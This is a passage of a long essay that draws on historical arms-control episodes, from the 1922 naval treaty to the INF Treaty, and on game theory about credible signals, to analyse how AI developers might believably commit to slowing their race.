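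France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks collapsed for the rest of President Eisenhower's term. Pressure to resume testing grew on both sides. Some Americans wanted to test small battlefield weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2003).

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, just under three years after the halt began, and soon exploded the largest bomb ever built. It must have started preparing while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Everyone could see when the moratorium ended, but the Soviet Union's preparations had already given it a head start.

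The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and that talks would open in Moscow. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

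They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree on how to check. The treaty bans explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries can often detect from a distance. It allows underground tests, which are easier to confuse with earthquakes, unless radioactive debris crosses a border. The negotiators never agreed on an inspection system, according to the Nuclear Museum, so each country relied on its own monitoring.

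The treaty is still in force, and it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks the treaty did little to limit their arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests more expensive.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty also survived some apparent breaches. American officials suspected Soviet "technical violations", but the two governments had an informal understanding not to criticise each other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). The United States also had accidents, including a 1970 underground test called Baneberry that leaked a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high.

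### Matching cuts, 1991

Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests depended on what other countries did, but President George H. W. Bush made most of his 1991 nuclear cuts without waiting for a Soviet response. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, announced similar steps eight days later. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, announced further cuts on successive days in January 1992.

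Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls these measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States acted on its own and challenged Moscow to do the same. Only Bush's proposals for talks and a further treaty required a Soviet response. He told Moscow about the plan just hours before announcing it. According to Koch's 2012 case study, crews took their bombers off alert the next morning, and by evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. The US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. By contrast, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

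The Soviet Union had more warheads, but it was collapsing. After a failed coup in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control those warheads. American short-range weapons in Germany had also lost much of their purpose, because Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe. Bush therefore risked little by making cuts first, and he kept thousands of long-range warheads in case the Soviets did not follow.

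The pledges were not legally binding and gave neither side a right to inspect the other. That made them quick to adopt, but left the United States unable to confirm how many warheads Russia had destroyed. In 2023 Russia announced that it had moved short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus.

### The biologists' pause, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that this recombinant DNA could create a dangerous microbe. On 26 July 1974 eleven scientists published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, and promised to do so themselves. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from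 animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself.

The leaders in the field stopped too. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the technique, both signed, giving up time and perhaps the chance to be first with a discovery. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, but a scientist who broke the pause could hardly have published the results without colleagues noticing.

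The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, together with lawyers and journalists, and replaced the pause with safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more strictly researchers had to contain it. The American government followed with guidelines in 1976.

Biologists argued about the drawbacks of caution much as AI developers do now. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale University had warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would slow the search for a cancer treatment and that scientists should accept some risk. Those who wanted the pause also had an interest in continuing research. Paul Berg, who led the group behind the letter, later wrote that researchers had feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions on molecular biology", according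 to *Trust in Science*.

### What the AI race has in common with these cases

The table compares the four cases with the AI race at the end of 2026.

| | Parties | Visibility | Cost pressure | Military value | Political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships** | Five states | High | Strong | High | End of a world war |
| **Nuclear tests** | Three states, with France outside | High in the atmosphere, low underground | Weak | High, but underground tests were a substitute | Cuban missile crisis |
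| **Short-range nuclear weapons** | Two states | Low | Strong in Moscow | Falling | Soviet collapse |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Many laboratories | Moderate, through publication | Weak | Uncertain | None |
| **AI** | Several companies, two main states | High for data centres, low for algorithms | Weak | High | None on this scale |

The number of parties does not look like the main obstacle. Five naval powers reached an agreement, and so did a whole scientific field.

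A large data centre, like a battleship under construction, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. But a better algorithm can make the same data centre produce a more capable model without any change that a satellite could photograph. If governments capped only data centres, developers would probably put more effort into algorithms, much as navies turned to cruisers when treaties capped battleships. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to verify, and an AI agreement that left out whatever was hard to verify might miss much of the race.

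AI developers face much less financial pressure to stop racing than the governments that built battleships did. Battleships earned nothing, and after the war taxpayers wanted to stop paying for them, whereas AI models earn revenue and investors are eager to fund better ones, as Anthropic's record share offering showed. A collapse in investment could change this, but developers cannot count on one.

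In 1922, naval rivals agreed to limit battleships even though most admirals still thought battleships won wars. But negotiators could divide up tonnage, and AI capability has no accepted measure of that kind. Japan also accepted a lower ratio because it expected to fall further behind in a race. If China is catching up in AI, as the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified, it has less reason to freeze its position.

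All three agreements between governments followed a major political shock. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed AI developers, but it changed politics far less than a world war or the Soviet collapse did. The biologists needed no such shock and, like AI developers, raised the alarm about their own work. But they paused only two kinds of experiment, for only a few months, and did so before a large industry had grown around the technique. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use it, in 1976.

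### Why famous successes can mislead

These cases are well known because restraint worked, at least for a time, so they cannot show how often it works. They are also a poor guide to why it worked unless we compare them with races that continued. For example, battleships were just as visible before 1914, but Britain and Germany kept building them until they went to war.

A race may also stop because the rivals no longer want to continue it. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz thought the Washington treaty might have been "irrelevant", since voters would not have paid for the ships anyway. Costlow argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. He quotes Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, as saying there was "no chance" of building the fleet he had planned.

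Maurer replies that the result was far from inevitable. Before the conference, Britain expected to build at least eight new capital ships, and the US Navy insisted on finishing the 1916 programme. An agreement that allowed a large build-up seemed more likely than the cuts Hughes proposed. Maurer is more convincing on the size of the cuts, though Costlow's evidence shows that governments already wanted to save money. That wish had not stopped them, since the Americans kept building after Britain cut back alone.

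The 1991 case raises the strongest suspicion that the rivals gave up something they no longer needed. The 1963 treaty raises some of the same suspicion, because underground tests could replace most of the tests it banned. The 1958 moratorium and the biologists' pause raise little, because they covered work that the participants still valued highly. These were also the two shortest halts, lasting just under three years and about seven months respectively, although the biologists always meant theirs to be temporary. AI developers would also be giving up something they value highly.

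## How did earlier attempts at restraint fail?

When a race continues, outsiders often cannot tell whether a rival refused to stop, cheated, or never received an offer it could accept. The seven cases below run from 1912 to 2019, and private papers, defectors and later disclosures reveal much more about them than people knew at the time.

### A refusal: the naval holiday, 1912 to 1914

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "holiday" from building battleships. If Germany dropped the three it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. If Germany added ships instead, Britain would build two for each extra German one. He repeated the idea twice in 1913, offering to cancel four British ships for two German ones.

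German officials sent mixed public signals. The newspaper report *A Naval Agreement* says that in early 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, Germany's navy secretary, said Germany would very willingly consider a reasonable British proposal. The German chancellor told parliament that no formal offer had arrived. In February 1914 Tirpitz also used the lack of a formal offer as an excuse, but added that Germany would reject one if it came.

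German papers quoted by Maurer (2014) leave little doubt that the men who made the decision opposed Churchill's proposed naval holiday. Berlin had privately asked Britain to stop mentioning it in public, and in February 1914 the Kaiser wrote to his chancellor that he wanted the "endless and dangerous subject" of arms limits put away for good. Others in Berlin were more open to a deal. The chancellor and the treasury wanted to spend less on ships, and Tirpitz feared that parliament might come to support Churchill's plan. But the Kaiser consistently sided with Tirpitz, so anyone who concluded in early 1914 that the proposal had failed would have been right.

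Churchill had mixed motives. He told colleagues in May 1914 that he did not expect agreement, and Maurer notes that a German refusal would have helped him defend naval spending at home. Yet he also prepared an agenda for talks at the German port of Kiel, including mutual inspections, which suggests that he would have accepted a deal. The British foreign secretary stopped him from going.

### One holdout: fission research, 1939

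In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that each split might release neutrons that would split more atoms. That would make a bomb possible, and he feared Hitler might build it. On 2 February he warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might soon cable to propose secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

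The proposal reached Paris at the end of March. Under it, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists promised support, and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University held back their own results. The French replied that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American laboratory's work on neutrons had already reached the press. Szilard answered that this work was harmless. The French published anyway, and Szilard's scheme collapsed. The French paper helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

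Weart found other reasons for the French refusal in letters and interviews (*Scientists with a secret*, 1976). The French believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another famous physicist had proposed it.

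Physicists did eventually censor themselves, though in April 1939 it might have seemed that they never would. By the summer of 1940 France was falling to Germany, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Columbia had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it could not, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen but never obtained enough of it.

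This secrecy stopped publication while research continued, so it helped the United States win the race but did nothing to end it. It also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

### An offer the rival was unlikely to accept: the Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of American experts and officials proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The United States would hand over its bombs at a later stage.

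Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman appointed to present the plan, made it harsher. His version, announced in June, removed the Security Council veto on nuclear matters, so the Soviet Union could not block penalties against itself. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress. Baruch, he argued, was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

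The Soviet Union replied with an equally one-sided plan. Under it, every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption.

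Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the experts behind the original plan believed in it, but that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating for propaganda. Some historians think Baruch offered the most he thought was safe, while others think he designed his plan to be refused. American officials never considered concessions on the plan as a whole, according to an official history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The United States also tested a bomb 17 days after Baruch's speech (Atomic Archive, *The Beginnings of the Cold War*).

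Historians have since used Stalin's papers to study the Soviet side. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to add international inspection to the Soviet proposals. A Soviet adviser had just warned that Moscow was weakening its position in the debate by seeming to oppose all inspection, which suggests that Stalin's change was not a real concession. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

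In December 1946, Stalin probably would not have accepted any plan that was acceptable to Washington. But the Soviet rejection of Baruch's terms was poor evidence of that, because a Soviet leader who wanted a deal would also have had good reason to reject them.

### An attempt nobody made: the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials then called for a hydrogen bomb, which could be up to a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The government's main scientific advisers opposed building one. Two of them, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. The pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could be sure of having a working bomb without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

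Nobody put Fermi and Rabi's idea to Moscow, or even to Truman. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that there was no record of anyone asking either man to explain it further. Truman made his decision in a seven-minute meeting in January 1950. He asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, they nodded, and he said "we have no choice". Bundy blames secrecy, which limited the debate to a handful of people, and hostility between the two camps of advisers, which left nobody looking for a middle course. He thinks Truman was right to build the bomb rather than give it up alone, but that someone should have shown him a third option.

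Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, made a last attempt in 1952. He argued that the first full test would end the last chance of blocking the weapon. He was then serving on an official disarmament panel with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA, as the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record. Bush took his case to the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who thought it was too late to change the plan. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for this reason, and it went ahead on 1 November 1952. (Bundy was the panel's secretary, so he was close to the people whose advice he later defended.)

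Waiting probably would not have weakened the United States much militarily. The physicist Herbert York, whose work Bundy cites, later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still had time to catch up. The United States also had far more atomic bombs.

It is much less certain whether Stalin would have accepted a test ban. Bundy found no sign that the Soviet government hesitated to build the weapon. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity. But a test ban would have required them to trust the Americans much less than a promise not to do research would have. In 1950 it would have been wrong to say that the Soviet Union had refused to give up the hydrogen bomb, because nobody had asked it to.

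### Hidden cheating: Soviet biological weapons, 1972 to 1992

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. Three years later it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and many others in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

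The first public clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and in 1980 raised the matter with the Soviet government, which blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

Better evidence took another decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

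In the mid-1970s, most people would have considered the Biological Weapons Convention a success, although the Soviet Union was already violating it. An American who said in 1980 that the convention had failed to restrain the Soviet Union would have been right, but could not have proved it to a sceptic.

Without inspections, the United States also got no credit for keeping its word. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only in 1991, when he visited their old weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work.

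### A failure that was not final: missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of western Europe but not most of the United States. NATO responded in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision to offer negotiations on limiting such missiles while preparing to station 572 new American ones in Europe from late 1983. This gave Moscow a deadline and a reason to bargain.

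In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Many people thought he wanted a refusal, since he was offering to trade missiles not yet in place for hundreds already deployed. Alexander Haig, his secretary of state, thought it absurd to expect the Soviets to agree, and they rejected the proposal.

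In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, drafted a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have left each side 75 missile launchers in Europe, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, the day after the West German parliament approved the deployment of American missiles.

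By then the two governments had been negotiating for two years and had turned down a formal offer and an informal compromise. Declaring the talks a failure would have been wrong as a forecast, however reasonable it seemed. New talks opened in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He at first insisted that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's plans for missile defence, but dropped that condition in February 1987.

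The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, went further than the zero option. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had let the other's inspectors onto its bases.

People still argue about why Moscow changed its mind. Supporters of the dual-track decision credit the American missiles, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes. Gorbachev lent this view some support in his memoirs by comparing the missiles to a pistol held to his country's head. Others credit Gorbachev himself, who wanted to reduce military spending and the danger of war. The missiles probably made a deal attractive, but they had been arriving for more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and his predecessors had not accepted the zero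 option.

### A public case that an agreement had died, 2013 to 2019

In 2013 the American government raised concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile, and in July 2014 it formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. It gave few details until late 2017, when it named the missile as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed tests over longer distances from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had tested the 9M729 that way, and then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher on land.

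Russia replied that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it put one on display. The Americans answered that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. Russia in turn accused the United States of having missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the US charge that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States then gave the six months' notice the treaty required and withdrew on 2 August 2019.

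The case that Russia had broken the treaty was strong, although the public never saw the underlying intelligence. It is less clear whether the United States had exhausted the alternatives to withdrawal. Trump had complained that the treaty did not bind China, which gave him a reason to leave regardless of what Russia did. The American military tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after the treaty ended. Some arms control experts had wanted Washington to offer inspections of the launchers in Romania in return for inspections of Russia's 9M729 missile. Russia proposed a version of this in October 2020, but NATO dismissed it because Russia had already deployed the missile.

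### What observers got wrong

People often read a refusal too broadly. Joliot-Curie turned down one plan from sponsors he hardly knew, and in 1981 the Soviet Union turned down terms close to those it accepted six years later. Removing a rival's stated objection and asking again can show how much it is refusing. When Szilard explained that the American result was harmless, the French still refused, which showed that timing was not their only objection. Tirpitz likewise showed the British that the stated objection was not the only one when he said that a formal offer would fare no better. Baruch never learned whether Stalin's objections to the veto and the stages were the real ones, because he didn't offer to change either.

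People also misjudged how far their rivals had got. The United States made the atomic bomb a top priority in 1941 partly because it feared a German bomb, but the German programme never came close to building one. The United States also overestimated Soviet progress during the missile race of the late 1950s. In the first years after the Second World War, however, it had underestimated the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four years.

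Overestimating or underestimating a rival can discourage restraint. A government that thinks its rival is about to overtake it is afraid to stop, while one that thinks it has a twenty-year lead sees little reason to bargain. Overconfidence can also make a government less willing to check on its rival's progress. Zaidi and Dafoe report that before 1949, many American policymakers were so sure of their lead that they opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

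## What makes an offer of restraint believable?

The American and Soviet governments both called for atomic disarmament in 1946, and neither convinced the other. A government that wanted its rival to disarm while it kept building weapons would have said much the same thing as a sincere one. AI developers have the same problem. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer that secretly plans to race gets a payoff of 0.4 if its rival pauses and 0.1 if its rival races, so it has as much reason as a sincere developer to call for restraint. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk" because making them does not directly change the speaker's payoff.

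A rival has better reason to believe an offer of restraint if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere developer would be unwilling to make. The sacrifice must be larger when the rivals distrust each other more, and rivals often create distrust by trying to protect themselves.

### Why caution can look like aggression

Many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain, which needed a large navy to protect its shipping. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended.

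The dilemma is worse when governments do not notice it. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive may assume that other countries know this too, and take their objections as proof of bad intentions. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told it that any nation that felt threatened should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". AI companies can make the same mistake. Anthropic wants to stay in the lead partly to set an example of caution, but its rivals mainly see a competitor building better models.

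According to Jervis, two conditions ease the dilemma. One is that defence has the advantage, so that a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack and nobody gains by striking first. The other is that observers can tell defensive moves from offensive ones. A fort cannot cross a border, for example, so a state that builds only forts shows it is not planning an invasion.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
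|---|---|---|
| **Moves look alike** | Even peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but everyone can be fairly safe |
| **Moves look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Very stable |

It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. The owner can search first but has to fix every serious flaw, while the intruder needs only one. If superintelligence made whoever had it first unbeatable, which is disputed, attack would have an extreme advantage.

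The second condition mostly fails for the models themselves, because a model that can defend a power grid can probably also attack one. Repairing software and publishing safety research are easier to recognise as defensive. But even defence can alarm a rival. Jervis points out that a shield against nuclear missiles looks threatening because its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. An America immune to cyberattack might worry China for the same reason. Training a more capable model therefore falls in or near the worst corner of the table, and developers who want to reassure each other will have to do so mainly by other means.

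### Steps that only a sincere rival would take

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of how rivals can build trust in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Sincere and insincere rivals both lose if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but only the insincere one would gain by cheating, so it gives up more by cooperating. A sincere rival should therefore be willing to take larger risks to cooperate, and the other side can use a step of the right size to tell which kind it faces.

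*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested the theory with a two-round game. In the second round, a sincere player earns $1 if both players cooperate and 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner. An insincere player earns 67 cents if both cooperate and $1 for cheating. Players of either type get 33 cents if neither cooperates, and nothing if they cooperate but their partner doesn't. The first round has the same payoffs, scaled up or down. Players know their own type but only the odds that their partner is sincere.

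Suppose those odds are one in three, the two rounds have equal stakes, and players take cooperation in the first round as proof of sincerity. A sincere player then earns an average of 89 cents over both rounds by cooperating in the first, and 78 cents by refusing. An insincere player earns 78 cents by cooperating in the first round and 89 cents by refusing, so it has no reason to pretend. But if the first round is worth only a fifth as much as the second, an insincere player earns 60 cents by pretending and 44 cents by refusing, so cooperation in the first round no longer proves sincerity.

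A step can also be so large that even a sincere player will not risk it. With these payoffs and one-in-three odds, the first round separates the two types if its stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second. At odds of one in ten, they must be between a fifth and a quarter of those stakes. Kydd concluded that sincere rivals can find a suitable step at any level of trust, but the less they trust each other, the more exactly they have to judge its size.

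Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. Sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85% when it was worth twice the second. As the theory predicts, pairs of sincere players cooperated most in the second round after intermediate stakes. But when initial trust was low, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, so real people seem to need more reassurance than Kydd's rational players.

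Costs can also fall at different times. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. Leaders sink costs when they mobilise troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. They tie their hands when they make a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon found it puzzling that the model's logic does not hold in every real case.

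A developer can back an offer of restraint by sinking a cost, such as by destroying some of its chips, or by tying its hands, such as by agreeing to forfeit money if it resumes training. The forfeit costs a sincere developer nothing as long as it keeps its word. But it could also stop the developer from responding if a rival cheated, so it should lapse in that case.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders can show their sincerity just by announcing that they will cooperate, if markets respond with costly enough adjustments. If investors believed that an AI company was about to slow down, its share price might fall, and an insincere company would not want to risk that. Anthropic's record share offering two months after Amodei's essay suggests that investors did not expect pacing to cost the company much. They may have thought that pacing would not happen,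 or that it would slow every company equally.

### How much should one step change a rival's mind?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose that 40 out of 100 possible rivals are sincere, and that 90% of sincere rivals and 20% of insincere ones would take a certain step. Then 36 sincere rivals and 12 insincere ones take it. Of those 48, 36 are sincere, so seeing the step should raise the estimate from 40% to 75%:

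(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

The result depends on the size of the step, because a costlier step puts off insincere rivals more than sincere ones. The percentages in this table are only illustrative:

| Step | Sincere rivals who take it | Insincere rivals who take it | Estimate if taken | Estimate if not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 98% | 80% | 45% | 6% |
| Moderate | 90% | 20% | 75% | 8% |
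| Large | 60% | 5% | 89% | 22% |
| Drastic | 10% | 0.5% | 93% | 38% |

Taking a token step is almost no evidence that a developer is sincere, although refusing to take one would be strong evidence that it is not. A drastic step, such as shutting down its data centres, would be very convincing, but so few sincere developers would go that far that not doing so is little evidence of insincerity.

Rivals can see the same step and draw different conclusions. If a suspicious rival thinks that 70% of insincere developers would take the moderate step, seeing a developer take it raises the rival's estimate that the developer is sincere only from 40% to 46%. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because distrust leads policymakers to dismiss the other side's signals. A developer should therefore choose steps that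 its most suspicious rival would find hard to dismiss.

A moderate step could still matter a great deal when a firm is near the threshold for stopping. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms would stop only if they thought it at least 38% likely that their rival would stop if they did, and a moderate step would raise an estimate of that likelihood from 15% to 44%.

### Small steps that invite a match

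Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that an arms race could run in reverse. In 1961 he told a student group at Harvard that each side in the Cold War already answered every threatening move with another, so each might also answer a peaceful move with a peaceful one. He said that words would be misunderstood until actions made them clear, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

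Osgood called his scheme GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. Its rules, which the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes from his 1962 book, require one side to announce a step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite a response. The steps should vary, covering science and trade as well as weapons. The side that starts should continue for a considerable time even if its rival does nothing, but take greater risks only as the rival reciprocates. Sarah Bidgood of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that Osgood later put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover in case the other side cheats. She sees GRIT in Kennedy's 1963 pledge on nuclear testing and Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts, although Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy said he had not heard of the idea until many years later.

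Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested GRIT in the laboratory. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices truthfully and sometimes retaliated when a player exploited it. Players cooperated more with it than with an opponent that made deceitful announcements, one that cooperated half the time, or one that silently copied the player's last move (tit-for-tat).

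GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end, when all four opponents cooperated in every round without announcing it. Steady cooperation can evidently get people to cooperate by itself, and GRIT may only make it happen sooner. Because the tit-for-tat opponent never communicated, the experiment can't show how much of GRIT's success came from the scheme and how much came from communicating at all. The players also knew that a wrong guess would not ruin them, which a government can't assume.

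Under Kydd's theory, small steps are a weak test of sincerity, because a patient cheat could match every one and wait for a larger step before cheating. Bidgood cites a similar objection from another scholar, Wheeler, that GRIT has no mechanism to keep a rival trustworthy as the stakes rise. In the Bayes example, a second moderate step would raise the estimate from 75% to 93% only if insincere rivals who faked the first step were no more likely than other insincere rivals to fake the second. They probably are more likely to, so the estimate should rise by less.

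Small steps are still useful, because they limit what either side can lose. Jervis recommends dividing a large exchange into many small ones, so that a side gains little by cheating once compared with continuing to cooperate. The steps then need to grow as trust does, or they stop providing new information. A step that a developer could reverse overnight is safe to take, but it shows less than one that would take months to undo.

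### When to forgive

A developer that matches its rival's moves must also decide what to do when the rival seems to cheat. The evidence will often be ambiguous. If the rival's data centre starts using more electricity, the rival might be training a secret model or serving more customers.

Suppose that neither of two developers wants to race, but each copies what the other seemed to do last month, and each has a 5% chance every month of mistaking restraint for racing. The first mistake comes after about ten months on average. The developer that makes it races, its rival copies it a month later, and they take turns racing until another mistake makes both race in the same month. After that, neither sees any restraint to copy, so they both race for ever.

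Developers can avoid this by forgiving some apparent violations. *Beyond Reciprocity* (Rumble, Willcox and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on repeated dealings between two parties, examines this policy. If each developer ignores one apparent violation in three, chosen at random, both hold back about 91% of the time.

Too much forgiveness makes constant cheating worthwhile. In the Sunday shops example, with the same payoffs and 5% error rate, two owners who each forgive one violation in three average about 2.9 a week each. An owner who opened every Sunday against such a neighbour would do worse, averaging 2.7. If the neighbour forgave two violations in three, opening every Sunday would bring in 3.3.

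How forgiving a developer should be also depends on what is at stake. It can overlook a doubtful report about a small training run, or ask for an explanation before responding. It is too dangerous to overlook signs of a breakout (a secret or sudden return to racing) that could become decisive before the developer had time to react.

### What AI developers could offer

Each of these moves would reassure rivals about something different, and an insincere developer could imitate some of them more easily than others:

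- *Admitting outside evaluators.* This costs little money, but the company risks leaks and embarrassment. Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and he asked governments to require it of Anthropic's rivals. A company that planned to race openly could admit evaluators too, and one that planned to cheat might do so if it controlled what they saw. Altman's quick promise to follow suit therefore says little about whether OpenAI would slow down. Evaluators are more useful in making later promises expensive to break, because they can report a violation.
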